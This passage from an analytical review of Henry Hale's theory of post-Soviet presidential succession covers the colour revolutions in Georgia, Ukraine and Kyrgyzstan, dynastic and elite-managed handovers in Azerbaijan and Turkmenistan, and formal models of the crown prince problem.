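Unity absorbed Fatherland–All Russia, and the combined party took the name United Russia. The Kremlin had neglected its earlier parties after elections, but it put real effort into this one. Hale argues that it did so because 1999 had frightened Putin's allies. Governors who had combined against one president could do it again, and next time there might be no candidate as popular as Putin to stop them. In 2003 United Russia obtained the first one-party majority in the Duma's ten-year history.

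The governors and oligarchs mostly kept their positions but lost the freedom to act as they had in 1999. In 2000 Putin reportedly reached an understanding with the oligarchs that let them prosper within limits. In 2004 and 2005 he ended direct elections for governors, then reappointed most of the incumbents, who now owed him their jobs. By 2007 his administration had almost complete editorial control of the three most influential television channels, so two of them could no longer campaign for rival successors.

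Backing the winning successor did not always secure his favor. Berezovsky had recommended Putin, helped to create Unity and found money for it, but the two men fell out after the election. Prosecutors later announced that they were investigating whether Berezovsky had financed the Chechen raid on Dagestan, which had begun days before Putin became prime minister.

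## Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, 2003 to 2005: departing presidents lose control

Yeltsin handed power to his heir, but three other post-Soviet presidents failed to do so over the next five years. After protests against rigged elections, Eduard Shevardnadze of Georgia resigned in November 2003, Leonid Kuchma's heir in Ukraine lost a repeat vote in December 2004, and Askar Akayev fled Kyrgyzstan in March 2005. Journalists named these events the Rose, Orange and Tulip Revolutions, and scholars usually group them as the colour revolutions.

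Hale (2006), in *Democracy or autocracy on the march*, argues that these revolutions were mainly struggles over the succession, not, as many Western observers thought, the work of foreign-backed civic activists.

If activists were the main cause of the presidents' loss of control, a large enough protest movement should have had a chance even against a president who was staying in office, and the new government should have remained more open than the old one. If the succession was the main cause, politicians and businessmen should have begun to abandon the president before the crowds gathered, and politics should have become less open again once they settled on a new leader.

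### Kuchma survives a murder scandal

Kuchma won a second five-year term in November 1999. In September 2000 Heorhiy Gongadze, a journalist who ran a website critical of the government, disappeared, and his headless body was later found in a forest outside Kyiv. In late November Oleksandr Moroz, the Socialist leader, presented recordings that one of Kuchma's bodyguards claimed to have made in the president's office. In the recordings, a voice resembling Kuchma's talked about getting rid of Gongadze. Kuchma denied ordering the murder, and no court has found him guilty of it.

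Thousands of people marched that winter under the slogan "Ukraine without Kuchma", but few governors or magnates joined them. Viktor Yushchenko, who later led the Orange Revolution, was then Kuchma's prime minister, and in February 2001 he and Kuchma signed a statement condemning the protest. Parliament dismissed Yushchenko that April. In the 2002 parliamentary election, his new bloc, Our Ukraine, won about 24 per cent of the party-list vote, roughly twice the share of Kuchma's bloc. Kuchma's side still formed a majority by winning over independents and some opposition deputies.

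He still had the means to do this. Levitsky and Way (2006) report in *Competitive Authoritarianism* that Ukrainian tax authorities routinely targeted businesses that financed the opposition. A businessman who defected in 2001 faced this for more than three years.

The failed protests of 2001 are useful evidence for Hale's argument because they involved the same president and the same scandal as the later crisis, but the elites stayed united. The comparison is imperfect, since in 2001 there was no stolen election to protest against and the opposition had not united behind a popular candidate.

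By 2004 Kuchma was a lame duck, even though the Constitutional Court had ruled in December 2003 that he could run again despite the two-term limit, because his first term had begun before the constitution took effect. Around the same time, some 80 per cent of Ukrainians did not want him to continue. In his 2005 memo, Hale argues that the murder evidence and the term limit together made it clear to others that Kuchma would not run. This evidence of what elites expected is weaker than the evidence from Russia, where Yeltsin had said he would go. Some Ukrainian elites may have thought for months that Kuchma was keeping his options open.

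### The Donetsk heir and his rivals

Kuchma had governed by balancing regional business groups. One, in the eastern industrial city of Donetsk, centered on the steel and coal magnate Rinat Akhmetov. Another came from Dnipropetrovsk, where Kuchma had begun his career and his son-in-law, Viktor Pinchuk, had made his fortune. Viktor Medvedchuk, the head of Kuchma's administration, led a group in Kyiv.

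Kuchma's chosen heir, Viktor Yanukovych, clearly belonged to the Donetsk group. He had governed the region until Kuchma made him prime minister in November 2002. According to Hale, western Ukrainian leaders and businesses that competed with Donetsk feared that he might crush their interests even if they supported him.

The eastern business groups were already unusually close to the state. *The Productivity Consequences of Political Turnover* (Earle and Gehlbach, 2014) cites data for 2002 on business groups that had one of their own people in parliament or the government. In the east, such groups owned more than one in four large firms, a far higher proportion than elsewhere.

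Some of Kuchma's people left him long before he named an heir. Petro Poroshenko, a confectionery magnate who had helped found the party that Yanukovych later led, and Roman Bezsmertnyi, who had been Kuchma's representative in parliament, joined Yushchenko's bloc in time for the 2002 election. Oleksandr Zinchenko, a deputy speaker from Medvedchuk's party, broke with it in 2003 and managed Yushchenko's presidential campaign. According to Hale, western Ukrainian elites and other businesses that had backed Kuchma in 1999 left him in 2004, as his presidency was ending. By then Yushchenko was the most popular opponent of the regime.

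The early departures fit the theory only loosely. Poroshenko and Bezsmertnyi left more than two years before Kuchma's term ended, so they cannot have been reacting to the choice of Yanukovych. They may have expected Kuchma to leave office in 2004, or they may have seen that Yushchenko was popular.

Many who had reason to fear Donetsk stayed with Yanukovych, including Pinchuk and Medvedchuk. Eastern businessmen spent heavily on his campaign and mobilised their workers to vote for him, though Earle and Gehlbach allow that some may have shared his views on language and on relations with Russia. The head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine told Earle and Gehlbach that a businessman's reputation made it "difficult to move from one cart to another". This difficulty in switching sides, which the simplest version of Hale's argument omits, helps explain why Ukraine's elites split into two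 camps when most of Russia's had ended up behind Putin. By one estimate, the two camps together spent more than 1 per cent of Ukraine's annual output on the campaign.

### The disputed vote

At first observers gave Yushchenko little chance of winning. The contest grew more violent as his support rose during 2004. In September somebody poisoned him with dioxin, which disfigured his face. Earle and Gehlbach think Yanukovych's operatives were probably responsible, but no court has convicted anyone.

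Yanukovych and Yushchenko each took about 40 per cent of the vote in the first round on 31 October. After the runoff on 21 November, the official count put Yanukovych about three points ahead, but exit polls had shown Yushchenko winning. Levitsky and Way estimate that the fraud affected around 10 per cent of the vote, which was enough to change the winner. Hundreds of thousands of people filled the Maidan, Kyiv's central square, and stayed there for weeks.

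The Kyiv city council refused to recognise the result on 22 November, one day after the vote. The city administration, led by Oleksandr Omelchenko, a mayor who had worked with Kuchma for years, helped house and feed protesters from other towns. On 27 November parliament voted that the result did not reflect the will of the people. Two days later Serhiy Tihipko resigned as both Yanukovych's campaign manager and head of the central bank. On 3 December the Supreme Court ordered a new runoff, which Yushchenko won on 26 December by about 52 per cent to 44.

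The order of events supports neither reading completely. Part of the elite had defected long before the vote, giving Yushchenko money, experienced organisers and a television station, Poroshenko's Channel 5. But the most important late defections came after the crowds appeared. Tihipko had stayed with Yanukovych throughout the campaign, when everybody already knew Kuchma was leaving, and resigned only after the crowds had shown that Yanukovych might not take office. Hale's theory can explain such defections as responses to a new public signal about who would win, but that signal came from protesters.

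The vote also divided Ukraine by region more sharply than elite calculations alone can explain. Yushchenko took less than 5 per cent in Donetsk and more than 95 per cent in Ternopil, in the west. Kuzio (2013), in *Competing National Identities and Democratization in Ukraine*, describes six cycles in the last century in which a national revival brought democratisation and a Russophile reaction followed. National identity probably explains this electoral map better than patronage does, and a governor in Ternopil who defied his voters would have had little of his political machine left to offer anyone. Identity explains the timing less well, because the western regions had the same identity in 1999, when most of their voters chose Kuchma over a Communist.

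### The bargain of December 2004

By early December neither side could govern, and each controlled something the other needed. On 8 December parliament passed a compromise package with 402 votes. Yushchenko got changes to the election law and a new electoral commission for the repeat vote, and his opponents got constitutional amendments that weakened the presidency he was about to win. From January 2006 parliament would appoint the prime minister and the ministers of defence and foreign affairs.

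Kuchma's camp, already worried about losing the election, had tried to pass similar changes earlier that year, but parliament narrowly rejected them. A network that expects to lose the presidency is safer if the next president has less power.

Hale thought this bargain gave Ukraine a better chance of staying democratic than Yushchenko's victory did, because it made losing the presidency less dangerous. A president who could not choose his own government would also have to make deals. Neither effect depended on Yushchenko keeping his promise to avoid machine politics.

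### Georgia and Kyrgyzstan regroup quickly

Shevardnadze began his last five-year term in April 2000 and made clear that he would respect the term limit. His party, the Citizens' Union, broke up the following year. Mikheil Saakashvili, his justice minister, resigned in September 2001 and went into opposition. Zurab Zhvania, the speaker of parliament, resigned from that post in November and later led another opposition party. Nino Burjanadze, who replaced Zhvania as speaker, also joined the opposition before the parliamentary election of November 2003. These three former allies of Shevardnadze then led the Rose Revolution.

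The official results put Shevardnadze's bloc first, while a parallel count by observers showed Saakashvili's party winning. On 22 November Saakashvili led a crowd into parliament, and Shevardnadze resigned the next day. Zhvania and Burjanadze stood aside for Saakashvili in the presidential election, which he won six weeks later almost unopposed. Within another month parliament had amended the constitution to make the presidency stronger than it had been under Shevardnadze.

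Akayev's last term was due to end in October 2005. He too had said he would not run again, but few people believed him, and his son and daughter stood in the parliamentary election of February and March. Protests began in the provinces, where losing candidates brought out their supporters. The national opposition leaders were again former insiders. Kurmanbek Bakiyev had been Akayev's prime minister, and Roza Otunbayeva his foreign minister. On 24 March a crowd took over the government building in the capital, Bishkek, and Akayev left the country.

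The same day, protesters freed Feliks Kulov, a former vice-president whom Akayev had imprisoned. He was the only politician likely to challenge Bakiyev seriously. In May Kulov agreed to stay out of the race in exchange for becoming prime minister, and Hale reports that Bakiyev also promised to weaken the presidency. Without his main rival, Bakiyev won easily in July.

| | Georgia | Ukraine | Kyrgyzstan |
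|---|---|---|---|
| President expected to leave | Shevardnadze, in 2005 | Kuchma, in 2004 | Akayev, in 2005 |
| Election that set off the crisis | Parliamentary, November 2003 | Presidential runoff, November 2004 | Parliamentary, February and March 2005 |
| Winner and official vote share | Saakashvili, about 96 per cent | Yushchenko, about 52 per cent | Bakiyev, about 89 per cent |
| Presidential powers soon afterwards | Increased | Reduced from January 2006 | Reduction promised but delayed |

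Hale described the Georgian and Kyrgyz results as near-90-per-cent victories, though Saakashvili's share was higher. These margins reflect how few serious rivals were left by the time people voted. In Ukraine, 44 per cent of voters chose the losing candidate, and the Donetsk group kept its factories, its party and much of its influence in the east. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the old president had already gone by polling day in Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, whereas Ukraine's repeat runoff was the contest to replace him.

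Georgia also shows that Hale's theory is unclear about timing. Saakashvili and Zhvania broke with Shevardnadze more than three years before his term ended. If elites may desert a president at any point in a five-year final term, nearly any desertion can count as a lame-duck effect. The theory would be easier to test if Hale specified how close to leaving office a president must be for the effect to begin.

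### What the losing side lost

Hale assumes that networks have good reason to fear being on the losing side. Earle and Gehlbach tested a similar claim by comparing Ukrainian firms before and after the Orange Revolution.

Eastern businessmen had many reasons to worry about the new government. Yushchenko replaced every regional governor, and governors had a large say over land, permits and state money. His first cabinet included almost no easterners. Investigators looked into several eastern businessmen, including Akhmetov, who left the country for a time. Politicians talked of taking back companies that magnates had bought cheaply under Kuchma, but the authorities seized only two.

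Earle and Gehlbach used records on 7,684 manufacturing enterprises for 1989 and 1992 to 2007. They measured productivity by how much a firm produced with a given amount of capital and labour, and asked whether it changed after 2004 according to how the firm's region had voted. In simplified form, their equation is:

output = f(capital, labour) + γ × (1 after 2004, otherwise 0) × (Yushchenko's share of the regional vote) + controls

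Output is in logarithms, and γ measures how much the output of firms in pro-Yushchenko regions rose relative to that of other firms after he took office. The controls remove permanent differences between firms, each firm's long-run trend, and anything that affected a whole industry in a given year. The last control matters because the east specialised in metals, and world metal prices moved sharply in those years.

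The estimate of γ was 0.186, with a standard error of 0.061. Yushchenko's vote share ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 across regions, a gap of 0.92, so firms in the region that supported him most gained about 17 percentage points in productivity relative to firms in the region that supported him least. For comparison, earlier research had found that privatisation raised the productivity of Ukrainian firms by about 12 per cent. The two groups of regions did not clearly diverge before 2004, and the gap widened each year afterwards. Without the controls for each firm's own trend, the estimate falls to 0.115 and is no longer statistically significant.

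The effect was concentrated among firms that depend most on national politics. For firms that had averaged more than 150 workers before 2004, the estimates imply a gap of about 26 points between the two extreme regions. For smaller firms, the gap was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was also larger among makers of machinery and transport equipment, which often sell to the state. Their output and use of capital rose in pro-Yushchenko regions, which suggests that the new government redirected contracts there.

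However, a relative loss does not mean that the losing firms were punished. Before 2004, firms in pro-Yushchenko regions were less productive than firms in the same industry elsewhere, but they seem to have caught up afterwards. Surveys found that business confidence rose in the western city of Lviv and did not fall in the three other places covered. Earle and Gehlbach cautiously conclude that western firms began to receive support that had previously gone to the east. On this evidence, the eastern firms lost an advantage, but their worst fears of expropriation mostly did not come true.

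The study also classifies firms by region, not by what their owners did. If a Donetsk factory owner secretly financed Yushchenko, the study would still count his firm among the losers. Earle and Gehlbach found no clear effect for the firms they could identify as belonging to politically connected business groups. They suggest that some oligarchs quickly made new connections, so those owners may have recovered from choosing the wrong side.

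### Weak parties and police

Lucan Way, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, attributes the colour revolutions mainly to the weakness of the regimes. In *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*, Way (2008) doubts that these events formed a wave and emphasises two longer-term conditions, the capacity of the state and ruling party and the strength of a country's ties to the West. He had developed the argument with Steven Levitsky in a study of thirty-five countries where elections were competitive but unfair. They found that countries with extensive Western ties became democratic. In the others, strong ruling organisations kept governments in power. Where those organisations were weak, governments were unstable, but democracy seldom followed.

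This helps explain why presidents who lost their allies also failed to contain street protests. Shevardnadze's government struggled to pay its police and had never recovered the territories Georgia lost in the wars of the early 1990s. Kuchma had no nationwide party of his own. A strong party can also reassure elites that their careers will survive a change of leader. Mexico's presidents each left after one six-year term, yet the ruling party held the presidency for seven decades.

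Organisational weakness explains the timing less well. Kuchma survived the Gongadze protests in 2001 with no stronger a party than he had in 2004. *Debating the Color Revolutions* (2009), a reply to Way, objects that he overlooks how long even very weak regimes can last. It attributes the incumbents' defeats to united oppositions, voter registration drives and election monitors, which persuaded people who might have stayed at home to vote for the opposition.

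In reply, Hale points out that nearly all the region's unpopular leaders tried to coerce their way through elections, but only those who were staying in power or had a popular heir succeeded. On this view, the weakness Way observes comes partly from the leader's expected departure, which makes police and officials slower to obey. Georgia could support either account, because the breakup of Shevardnadze's party may have caused his loss of control or may have been the first sign of it.

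Georgia's later retreat from democracy does not settle the matter either, because Levitsky and Way also expected governments like Shevardnadze's to fall without democracy replacing them.

### Private money

In *The Color of Money* (2010), Scott Radnitz argues that economic reform created a class of capitalists who were able to defect and whose interests sometimes conflicted with those of the regime. After fraudulent elections, they financed protests and showed others how widespread the discontent was. Countries that did not privatise had no such class, and their oppositions were smaller and weaker.

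Hale's theory mostly assumes that elites have resources of their own to bring to a new patron. Radnitz explains why this was true in some countries but not others. Poroshenko owned his factories and his television channel, so he brought both to Yushchenko when he changed sides. In Belarus or Uzbekistan, where the state kept far more of the economy, a manager who turned against the president could expect to lose the factory at once. Private wealth also helps explain the provincial protests in Kyrgyzstan, where a local businessman could pay for buses and food without a national party's help.

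However, private wealth does not predict which side its owners will take. Ukrainian magnates helped re-elect Kuchma in 1999, and some of them funded the campaign against his chosen successor in 2004. Kazakhstan had also privatised widely, and in 2001 a group of businessmen and officials there founded an opposition movement. But President Nursultan Nazarbayev was not leaving, and courts soon jailed two of the movement's leaders. Most elites stayed with Nazarbayev. This suggests that private wealth made it possible for elites to defect, and that they were more inclined to do so when they expected the president to leave.

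### Imitation across borders

The three revolutions took place within seventeen months and used very similar methods. In a 2007 article, Mark Beissinger attributed this to imitation. Serbian protesters had provided a model in October 2000, when they brought down Slobodan Milošević with a youth movement, a united opposition, independent vote counts and a mass protest once officials announced a false result. Veterans of the Serbian movement trained Georgians and Ukrainians, and each success encouraged further attempts, including in countries where conditions were less favourable.

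Hale's theory does not predict any of this copying. Nor does it easily explain the Serbian case, since Milošević was running for another term in 2000. But the timing of presidential terms can explain some of the clustering without imitation. Kuchma, Shevardnadze and Akayev had each won what was expected to be their final five-year term between November 1999 and October 2000, so three successions were due in 2004 and 2005 whatever happened in Serbia. Protesters who copied the model in Belarus in March 2006 failed. Lukashenka had removed his term limit by referendum in 2004, and he remained popular with much of the country.

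Imitation may also have affected the elites. After the protests in Kyiv, officials in Bishkek knew that a crowd could defeat a president and that their colleagues had seen the same pictures. This could help explain why Akayev's government collapsed in a single day, with much smaller crowds than Ukraine's. If so, Ukraine's example sped up a shift in expectations that the approaching succession had already begun.

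### Hale's forecasts by 2014

Hale expected Georgia and Kyrgyzstan to close again under their new leaders, then reopen when those leaders left. Georgia followed this path fairly closely. Saakashvili cleaned up the traffic police, and Hale considers him the only post-Soviet leader outside the Baltics who seriously tried to reduce patronalism in society. But in November 2007 his police violently broke up peaceful demonstrations, and critics accused him of restricting independent media. In October 2012, a year before his final term ended, his party lost the parliamentary election after a scandal over torture in prisons.

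Political competition in Kyrgyzstan narrowed, as Hale expected, but it opened up again before the president was due to leave. After protests in November 2006, Bakiyev accepted a constitution that reduced his powers, but he recovered most of them within weeks. He won re-election in July 2009 in a vote that observers criticised, then lost power in a violent uprising the following April, with more than four years of his term left.

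Hale's hopes for Ukraine depended on the 2004 amendments, and he had warned that a court might strike them down. One objection he cited, from the American judge Bohdan Futey, was that parliament had passed parts of the reform too soon after rejecting them. In September 2010, a few months after Yanukovych had finally won the presidency, the Constitutional Court annulled the amendments on a different procedural ground. The Ukrainian political scientist Olexiy Haran described the country as sliding back into "soft" authoritarianism.

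The order of events complicates this apparent success for Hale's theory. Yanukovych built a parliamentary majority with the help of defectors from other parties in March 2010, when the weaker presidency was still in force. Elites were therefore regrouping around him before he recovered the powers that were supposed to attract them. His growing strength may have partly caused the court's decision.

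Yanukovych fell in February 2014 after months of protest. He had about a year left in his first term and could have run again, so, like Bakiyev, he was not a lame duck by the calendar. Hale later wrote that a ruler's blunders can also set off a crisis, citing Yanukovych's attacks on the protesters. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. Way's account fits both cases more easily, because in it a president with weak organisations can fall at any time.

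Earle and Gehlbach (2015) point out in *How Political Turnover Affects Economic Performance* that Oleksandr Turchynov, the acting president, replaced the governors with his own allies, as all Ukrainian presidents do.

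## Azerbaijan in 2003 and Turkmenistan in 2006: successions without a split

Less than six weeks before Shevardnadze resigned in Georgia, officials in neighbouring Azerbaijan declared the dying president's son the winner of the election to replace him. Three years later, President Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan died without naming an heir, and a deputy prime minister took over the same day. Both presidents had headed single pyramids and had been ill, but the main networks did not divide between rival candidates in either country.

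### Heydar Aliyev hands over to his son

Heydar Aliyev, a former KGB general, had run Azerbaijan in Soviet times and returned to power in 1993, after the country's first two presidents lost power during a losing war over Karabakh. He negotiated a ceasefire and, in de Waal's account, imposed order at the expense of political pluralism. By 2003 he was eighty and gravely ill, and Hale counts him as a lame duck because of the illness.

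Azerbaijan's elites had years to get used to the idea that Ilham Aliyev would succeed his father, Heydar. Agence France-Presse reported in December 1999 that a dynasty was in the making. A referendum in August 2002 changed the line of succession so that the prime minister, rather than the speaker of parliament, would take over if the president could not serve. Ilham became prime minister a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) pointed out that month that his accession would be the first dynastic succession in a post-Soviet state. openDemocracy reported that Heydar withdrew from the presidential race in his son's favour on 2 October, while in hospital in Cleveland, Ohio. Officials credited Ilham with about 77 per cent of the vote on 15 October. Violence followed the election, but Transitions Online's *Managing Succession* notes that the country avoided the widespread bloodshed many had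 feared. Heydar died in December.

Jason Brownlee, a political scientist who studies hereditary rule, describes the usual method in an article for the online magazine Jadaliyya. A president who wants his son to succeed him obstructs other candidates, promotes the son informally and changes institutions until the succession is effectively settled. All of these steps except the informal promotion are public, so a minister in Baku who privately thought Ilham a poor choice knew that every other minister had also seen him become prime minister.

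Ramiz Mehdiyev, who had headed the presidential administration since the mid-1990s and oversaw appointments, was well placed to organise an alternative to Ilham. *Azerbaijan Purges Its Old Elites Amid Accusations of Pro-Russian Pensioners’ Plot* (Kitachaev, 2025) reports that many observers think Mehdiyev played the deciding role in securing the presidency for Ilham. Mehdiyev belonged to the network that held most of the senior posts, which came from Nakhchivan, the Aliyevs' home region. Unlike Yanukovych's network in Ukraine, Ilham's already dominated the government, so his promotion barely changed the balance among networks.

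Radnitz (2012) argues in *Oil in the Family* that the main danger to the regime came from factions inside it. Civil society was weak, foreign governments gave the opposition little support, and those with political power also owned much of the property. This last point fits his earlier work on private wealth, since a minister in Baku whose income depended on his ministry would have had little to offer a challenger. Oil money also gave elites a reason to avoid a fight. The largest revenues came after the succession, once the pipeline from Baku to the Turkish coast had opened, so in 2003 only the expectation of them could have influenced elites.

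Hale describes Heydar Aliyev as popular too, but it is hard to check whether that popularity passed to Ilham. The Los Angeles Times (2003) found the public so fearful a month before the vote that it was hard to know whether people considered Ilham a worthy successor, and the official result does not settle the question.

### Niyazov dies without an heir

Niyazov had ruled Turkmenistan for twenty-one years. Rumours of his poor health had long circulated, and in October 2006 he admitted that he was too ill to fast during Ramadan. But his German cardiologist publicly declared him healthy not long before he died. Officials therefore had reason to think about the succession, but without a term limit they had no date by which to choose a side. Niyazov also regularly purged anyone who might have become an alternative.

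State television announced Niyazov's death on 21 December. Under the constitution, the speaker of parliament, Öwezgeldi Atayev, should have become acting president. Crisis Group's *Turkmenistan after Niyazov* (2007), the most detailed account from the time, says that news of Atayev's dismissal and arrest followed almost at once. The Security Council and the cabinet instead chose Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, a former dentist who had been health minister since 1997 and a deputy prime minister since 2001.

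State television named Berdimuhamedow head of the commission arranging the funeral before they announced this, according to RFE/RL's *Turkmenistan Names Interim Leader* (2006). Officials with Soviet careers probably understood that he would be the successor, since Andropov, Chernenko and Gorbachev had each chaired the funeral commission of the leader he replaced. The appointment was a focal point in Hale's sense. It gave Berdimuhamedow no legal claim to the presidency, but it let officials across the country guess whom their colleagues would now obey.

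Akmurat Rejepov, the chief of the Presidential Guard, made it dangerous to back anyone but Berdimuhamedow. He had served in the KGB, had survived all of Niyazov's purges and had protégés throughout the security services. A Turkmen source told Crisis Group that Berdimuhamedow could supply the money and Rejepov the guns. The regular army was poor and badly equipped, and its conscripts worked as street sweepers and cotton pickers. The defence minister was reported to have been arrested but soon reappeared, and Crisis Group thinks the new rulers may have held him briefly to keep him from interfering.

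On 26 December the People's Council, an assembly of some 2,500 officials, elders and elected representatives, met to discuss the succession. It changed the law so that an acting president could stand for election, and lowered the minimum age from fifty to forty. These changes allowed Berdimuhamedow, the acting president, to run at forty-nine. The council kept the requirements that candidates speak fluent Turkmen and have lived in the country for fifteen years, which excluded the exiled opposition and Niyazov's two children. Niyazov's son Murat, a businessman in Belgium, had hoped to succeed him. Five approved candidates ran against Berdimuhamedow on 11 February 2007, and officials reported a turnout of 99 per cent and an easy victory for him.

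Hale's description of these events as a swift elite agreement may be too gentle. Bohr (2007), in *Nations in Transit 2007*, calls them a "mini-constitutional coup", and three days after the death RFE/RL (2006) took the security forces' activity as a sign that a power struggle had begun. Very little reliable information left the country, so it is hard to tell whether most officials agreed to the choice or learned of it after a few men had made it. The speed of the succession is better documented. Berdimuhamedow's allies removed Atayev, who held the only office that would have made it clear to everyone whom to follow, before anyone could gather around him.

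It also helped that a handful of officials in the capital could settle the succession themselves. Turkmenistan had no free television and no oligarchs with independent fortunes, and its governors had no secure political machines because Niyazov constantly reshuffled local officials. Nobody outside the group in the capital therefore had the means to finance a second candidate.

### The crown prince problem

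A ruler who names no heir leaves his supporters to fight over the succession when he dies. If he names one, they can gather around the heir while the ruler is still alive, and the heir may try to take power early. The political scientist John Herz named this the crown prince problem in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock developed it in his 1987 book *Autocracy*. *The prince* (Konrad and Mui 2017) confirms with a formal model that an appointed successor is unusually dangerous to the ruler, although the appointment also changes how the other contenders fight each other.

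Zhou (2021), in *Last step to the throne*, asks how the relationship between a ruler and an heir changes over the years. In his model the heir has some amount of power S, between 0 and 1, relative to the ruler. Each period runs as follows:

1. If there is no heir, the ruler decides whether to name one. The ruler may then die, and this becomes more likely with every period. If the ruler dies with no heir, the regime falls into chaos. An heir in place takes the throne with probability S + w (or with certainty if the sum exceeds 1), where w is the protection that law or custom gives him.
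2. If the ruler lives, the heir chooses whether to try for a large or a small increase in his power.
3. He decides whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability S.
4. If he stays loyal, the ruler decides whether to remove him.

The heir receives R if he gains the throne, and loses b if he fails or the ruler removes him. The ruler collects an income each period, plus a reward if the heir takes over peacefully after the ruler's death.

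A simplified version shows how fear can produce a coup that neither side wanted. Suppose the heir expects one of two things to happen next if he stays loyal. Either the ruler removes him, with probability q, or the ruler dies first. Leave out discounting and any further growth in his power, and assume that S + w is no more than 1. The payoffs are:

coup now: S × (R + b) − b

waiting: (1 − q) × (S + w) × (R + b) − b

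A coup is the better choice when q is greater than w/(S + w). The size of the prize and the penalty cancel out, so the heir's greed doesn't affect this comparison. With w at 0.3, an heir whose power S is 0.5 does better to strike once he puts the chance of removal above 37.5 per cent. If S is only 0.1, he does better to wait unless the chance exceeds 75 per cent. A powerful heir will therefore strike at a lower chance of removal, and a ruler who knows this has more reason to remove him, which gives the heir more reason to strike.

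A healthy ruler has many years of income to protect, so he removes an heir whose power passes a certain limit. A dying ruler has little income left to protect and would forfeit the reward for a peaceful transfer if he removed the heir. In Zhou's full model, a long relationship is therefore peaceful at first, while the heir is too weak to be a threat, and again when the ruler is close to death. Conflict is most likely in between, when the heir has grown strong and the ruler is still well. An heir in that position may deliberately limit his influence for a time. A ruler should wait longer to appoint a candidate who is stronger at the start.

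Zhou offers some historical support from imperial China, where custom gave an empress's son a stronger claim than the sons of other consorts. Of the 46 heirs who were sons of an empress, 4 (8.7 per cent) came into conflict with the ruler, compared with 20.1 per cent of other heirs. Zhou also identifies 27 crown princes who lost the title, 21 of whom were executed, so heirs had reason to fear removal.

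A fixed order of succession can have the opposite effect when it gives the ruler an heir who is already powerful. Salman of Saudi Arabia inherited a crown prince when he became king in 2015, removed him within months, and in 2017 replaced the next one with his own son. Brothers raise the danger because they are close to the ruler in age and have had decades to build support. A son usually starts with less power and can wait. Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, studied 28 European states over 800 years. They used monarchs' natural deaths to separate the effect of succession from the effect of unrest that might have caused it. Successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, but less so where the rule was that the eldest son inherited.

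The handover in Azerbaijan fits Zhou's model fairly well. Ilham gained the office that put him next in line only four months before his father died, when his father had little reason to remove him and he had little reason to hurry. His informal grooming had begun years earlier, though, so the model's moment of appointment is hard to date. Turkmenistan fits less well. Niyazov refused to build up an heir, as one would expect of a ruler who feared rivals more than he cared about what came after him. But the model assumes that a ruler's death without an heir leads to chaos, whereas Turkmenistan had a new president within hours. The model also leaves out other officials as independent players, so it cannot explain how a few of them settled on a successor themselves.

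### When elites accept a son

Tullock thought hereditary succession could suit the elite as well as the ruler. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol summarise his argument as one about insurance, in which a son's accession protects the elite from a power struggle that could destroy them. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, Brownlee (2007) tested this with data on 258 non-monarchical rulers since the Second World War who had held power for at least three years.

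Only twenty-two of the rulers offered a usable case of potential hereditary succession. Many of the others had no suitable son. Brownlee also excluded cases such as Iraq and Romania, where a favoured son was waiting but the regime fell for other reasons. He then compared rulers who had risen through an existing party with rulers who had come to power before their party existed. He reasoned that a party that has already chosen one leader gives elites an accepted way to choose the next. Without that experience, a son may be the only candidate they can all expect each other to accept.

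| | Cases | A son took office | No son took office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler came before the party | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Party came before the ruler | 15 | 3 | 12 |

Brownlee reports that this difference accounts for 77 per cent of the outcomes, or seventeen of twenty-two (the five sons in the first row plus the twelve cases without one in the second). Always predicting that no son would succeed would have been right in fourteen cases, or 64 per cent, so the party's history adds only three correct predictions. If the party's history made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would still occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and reclassifying one or two countries would weaken the result considerably.

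In the study's first group, all five rulers who groomed a son succeeded in installing him. This does not mean that grooming always works, because a ruler who expects resistance may never try. Bohr's *Making dynastic rule fashionable again* similarly offers the rule of thumb that the more consolidated a regime is, the more openly its ruler can groom an heir. Some later attempts went badly. Good Authority, a political science site, notes arguments that the plans of Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Ali Abdullah Saleh in Yemen to install their sons contributed to the upheavals there after 2010.

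Heydar Aliyev created Azerbaijan's ruling party, and it had never chosen another leader, so Brownlee's argument explains well why its members accepted his son Ilham. Turkmenistan fits the argument only superficially. Niyazov had risen through the Communist Party, which he later renamed, and his son Murat did not succeed him. But the party played no visible part in choosing Berdimuhamedow. Murat seems to have failed because he lived abroad, had little support from his father and reportedly could not speak Turkmen.

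### The heir's promise to his predecessor's allies

Hale offers Ilham Aliyev's treatment of his father's partners as a reason for networks to doubt that an heir will keep the old bargain.

For two years Ilham moved cautiously. The CACI Analyst (2005) counted only four ministers dismissed, one of them truly influential, and observers quoted by Human Rights House (2005) attributed his passivity to fear of his father's core team. Then on 19 October 2005, less than three weeks before a parliamentary election, the authorities arrested Farhad Aliyev, the powerful economics minister (no relation to the president), and accused him of planning a coup. They reportedly detained Ali Insanov, the health minister, the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Reformist Ministers Ousted in Azerbaijan* described the arrests as a victory for hardliners over reformers, so Ilham may have been settling a quarrel among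 his father's allies as well as breaking a bargain with some of them.

Mehdiyev kept his post under Ilham for sixteen years, until 2019, when the president retired many of his father's officials and the network of his wife's family, the Pashayevs, gained influence. In October 2025 the authorities put Mehdiyev, aged eighty-seven, under house arrest on suspicion of treason and of plotting to seize power with Russian help. Kitachaev finds no serious evidence of a plot. He notes that state media now describe former officials' property as criminally acquired, which would allow the regime to give it to others. In Turkmenistan the break came much sooner. The Presidential Guard helped Berdimuhamedow take power, and less than five months later, in May 2007, he dismissed Rejepov. A court reportedly sentenced Rejepov to a long prison term.

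These men had good reason to doubt an heir's promise, but accepting it could still have been sensible. Suppose a network has assets worth 100 and sees a 60 per cent chance that the heir will leave them alone and a 40 per cent chance that he will take everything. Staying with him has an expected value of 60. If the network joins a challenger, its assets will be worth 130 if he wins and nothing if he loses. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, rebellion has an expected value of only 52, so the network stays with an heir it does not trust. At 50 per cent, the value of rebellion rises to 65 and the network leaves.

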